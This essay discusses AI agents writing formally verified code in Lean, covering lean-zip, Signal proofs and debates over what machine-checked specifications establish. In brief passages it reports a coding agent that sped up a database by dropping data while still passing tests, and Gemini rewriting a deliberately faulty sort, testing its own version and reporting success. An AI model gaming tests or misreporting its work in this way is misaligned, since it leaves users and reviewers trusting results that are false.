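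AI agents have built a compressor, lean-zip, with a proof of the round-trip property. It implements zlib in Lean, and its theorem covers every compression setting for inputs under 1 GB. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how agents repeatedly changed the program to make it faster while Lean checked the proof after each change. In one benchmark on 212 MB of data, lean-zip took 4.57 seconds and a Rust program took 5.77. Some other compressors were faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

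The theorem lets agents try risky changes without losing data, but it guarantees only the property it states. If the agents had to satisfy the round trip and were judged on speed alone, the best solution would be to return the file unchanged. Lorica mentions a similar case in which a coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the program still passed its tests.

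In 105 million runs, a later fuzz test of lean-zip found no memory errors in the application code but found two bugs outside the part that the proofs cover, according to results quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). kirancodes.me identifies one of them as a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. Lean's own protections probably explain why the application code had no memory errors, since the round-trip theorem is only about data. The theorem also covers only files that the compressor produced, so it doesn't establish what the decompressor does with a damaged or malicious file.

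### Properties chosen for a particular program

An incomplete specification can go beyond generic properties by stating a single claim about what matters most in a given program. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives an example from a blockchain, a shared record of transactions. Accounts must keep a reserve to pay fees, but an account may spend from the reserve if its recent activity meets certain conditions. The main theorem requires only that every accepted transaction can pay its fees when it runs, and doesn't mention the conditions for spending the reserve.

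A reader can judge this sentence without understanding the reserve rules, so it is a good specification to review. It is still incomplete, because a system that rejected every transaction would satisfy it. The proof, which took four person-weeks in July 2025, also covers only a model of the system.

Security properties can take much more work to state. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that proved properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One of them, forward secrecy, means that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. A reviewer has about 250 times fewer lines to check than if they had to read the proofs, but 26,000 lines is still a lot.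 People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the agents that wrote the proofs worked on their own.

### De Moura's case for trusting specifications

As such proofs became common in 2026, people disagreed about how much confidence they justify. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, makes one of the most optimistic arguments, that people can trust machine-checked specifications where they used to trust the programmer or the reviewer.

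Models now write code faster than people can review it, but with a proof, nobody has to trust the model. In the interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), de Moura explains that Lean users need to trust only its kernel. Anyone who doubts the kernel can export the proof and run it through other checkers, two of which have been formally verified. People can then concentrate on the specification, such as a requirement that money cannot disappear during a transfer.

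This works only if the specification is easier to judge than the code. That is clearly true of the rule about money, but less so of 26,000 lines about Signal and its processor. A second kernel doesn't help if the specification is wrong, because both kernels will accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. De Moura's best answer is that a team can choose properties short enough to review and add to them over time. The proofs then justify trust in those properties only.

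### Wayne's objection about obvious properties

Hillel Wayne, a consultant on formal methods, doubts that models choose the properties worth proving. His newsletter article *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* examines a project that controls which data a system may import. The model defined the rule as

canImport = P ∨ Q,

where P means that the policy allows unsigned data and Q means that the data is signed. It then added two properties to check:

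(¬P ∧ ¬Q) ⇒ ¬canImport and Q ⇒ canImport.

Both follow from the definition, so checking them reveals nothing about the system. The file didn't compile, which suggests nobody had run it.

Wayne argues that formal methods are worth the effort for subtler properties, which fail because of timing or a mistake several steps earlier. An expert working with a model produced one such property for a storage system, requiring every read to return a version at least as new as any saved before the read. Models seem to have the most trouble writing properties that require something to eventually happen, and Wayne and a client could not get Claude to write a good one.

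Wayne made this criticism in March 2026 and warned that it might soon be out of date. A stronger reply is that an obvious property can be valuable if the code is complicated. "The program doesn't crash" is about as obvious as a property can be, yet Anthropic and Theorem found hundreds of bugs by trying to prove it for existing compiled code. The properties in Wayne's example merely repeated a definition that the model had just written. His criticism is therefore strongest when a model writes both the description of the system and the claims about it.

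### Keles on the word "verified"

Alperen Keles, a researcher who is optimistic about formal verification, objects to the label "formally verified". *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) recommends "formally verifying X properties of Y" instead.

Keles compares a proof with a bug report, which shows that some input causes an error and can usually be confirmed by running the program. A proof covers all inputs, and a single mistake in the definitions, the model of the machine or the prover may undermine it. A computer can check the proof, but people still have to judge these other parts, which is much harder.

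Reputation used to partly make up for this. When researchers called a compiler verified, others assumed they hadn't proved something trivial, because the work took years and experts examined it closely. Some of those systems still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far more than experts can examine.

Stating which property was proved takes little effort and seems worthwhile. "Memory safety of the XML parser" is much more informative than "verified", but it leaves out that the proof assumes a single thread. Keles therefore also wants a list of what each proof assumes, and credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with providing one. He doubts that any single definition of "correct" exists for software close to the user, such as the layout of a screen.

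### Finding bugs and showing that code is correct

The last disagreement is over whether finding real bugs this way shows that the code is correct. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe a software package in Lean and look for errors. A few short prompts led to 16 proposed fixes. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs were real but deny that such a run shows the code to be correct. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services and so has an interest in this conclusion, but readers can check their reasons independently.

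A model's description of a program may not match the program. When researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a widely used database, in a formal language, it essentially reproduced the appendix of the paper on which Etcd's central algorithm is based. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. On the benchmark the researchers used, descriptions by leading models scored close to 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code. In the essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, formal-methods practitioners describe asking an early version of Gemini to test a deliberately faulty insertion sort. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested the new version and reported that it passed.

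The other reason is that the specification may not match what the user wants. For a queue that several parts of a program share, someone has to decide whether to prove memory safety, the order in which items leave, or some other property. A proof of one property doesn't establish the others.

Cherny's defenders can reply that finding bugs doesn't require a perfect description. If an inaccurate description suggests an error, a programmer can run the real code to see whether the error occurs, and a false alarm only wastes time. There is no similarly simple way to check whether a proof based on that description holds for the real code.

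Tolmach and Klaus suggest translating the program into its description mechanically, with fixed rules that experts can verify, or at least running both on the same random inputs and comparing the results. Anthropic and Theorem largely avoided the risk of a mismatch between the two by proving their property directly about the compiled program. They still relied on a model of the processor and Linux, but the same model can be used for every program, so fixing an error in the model benefits all of them.
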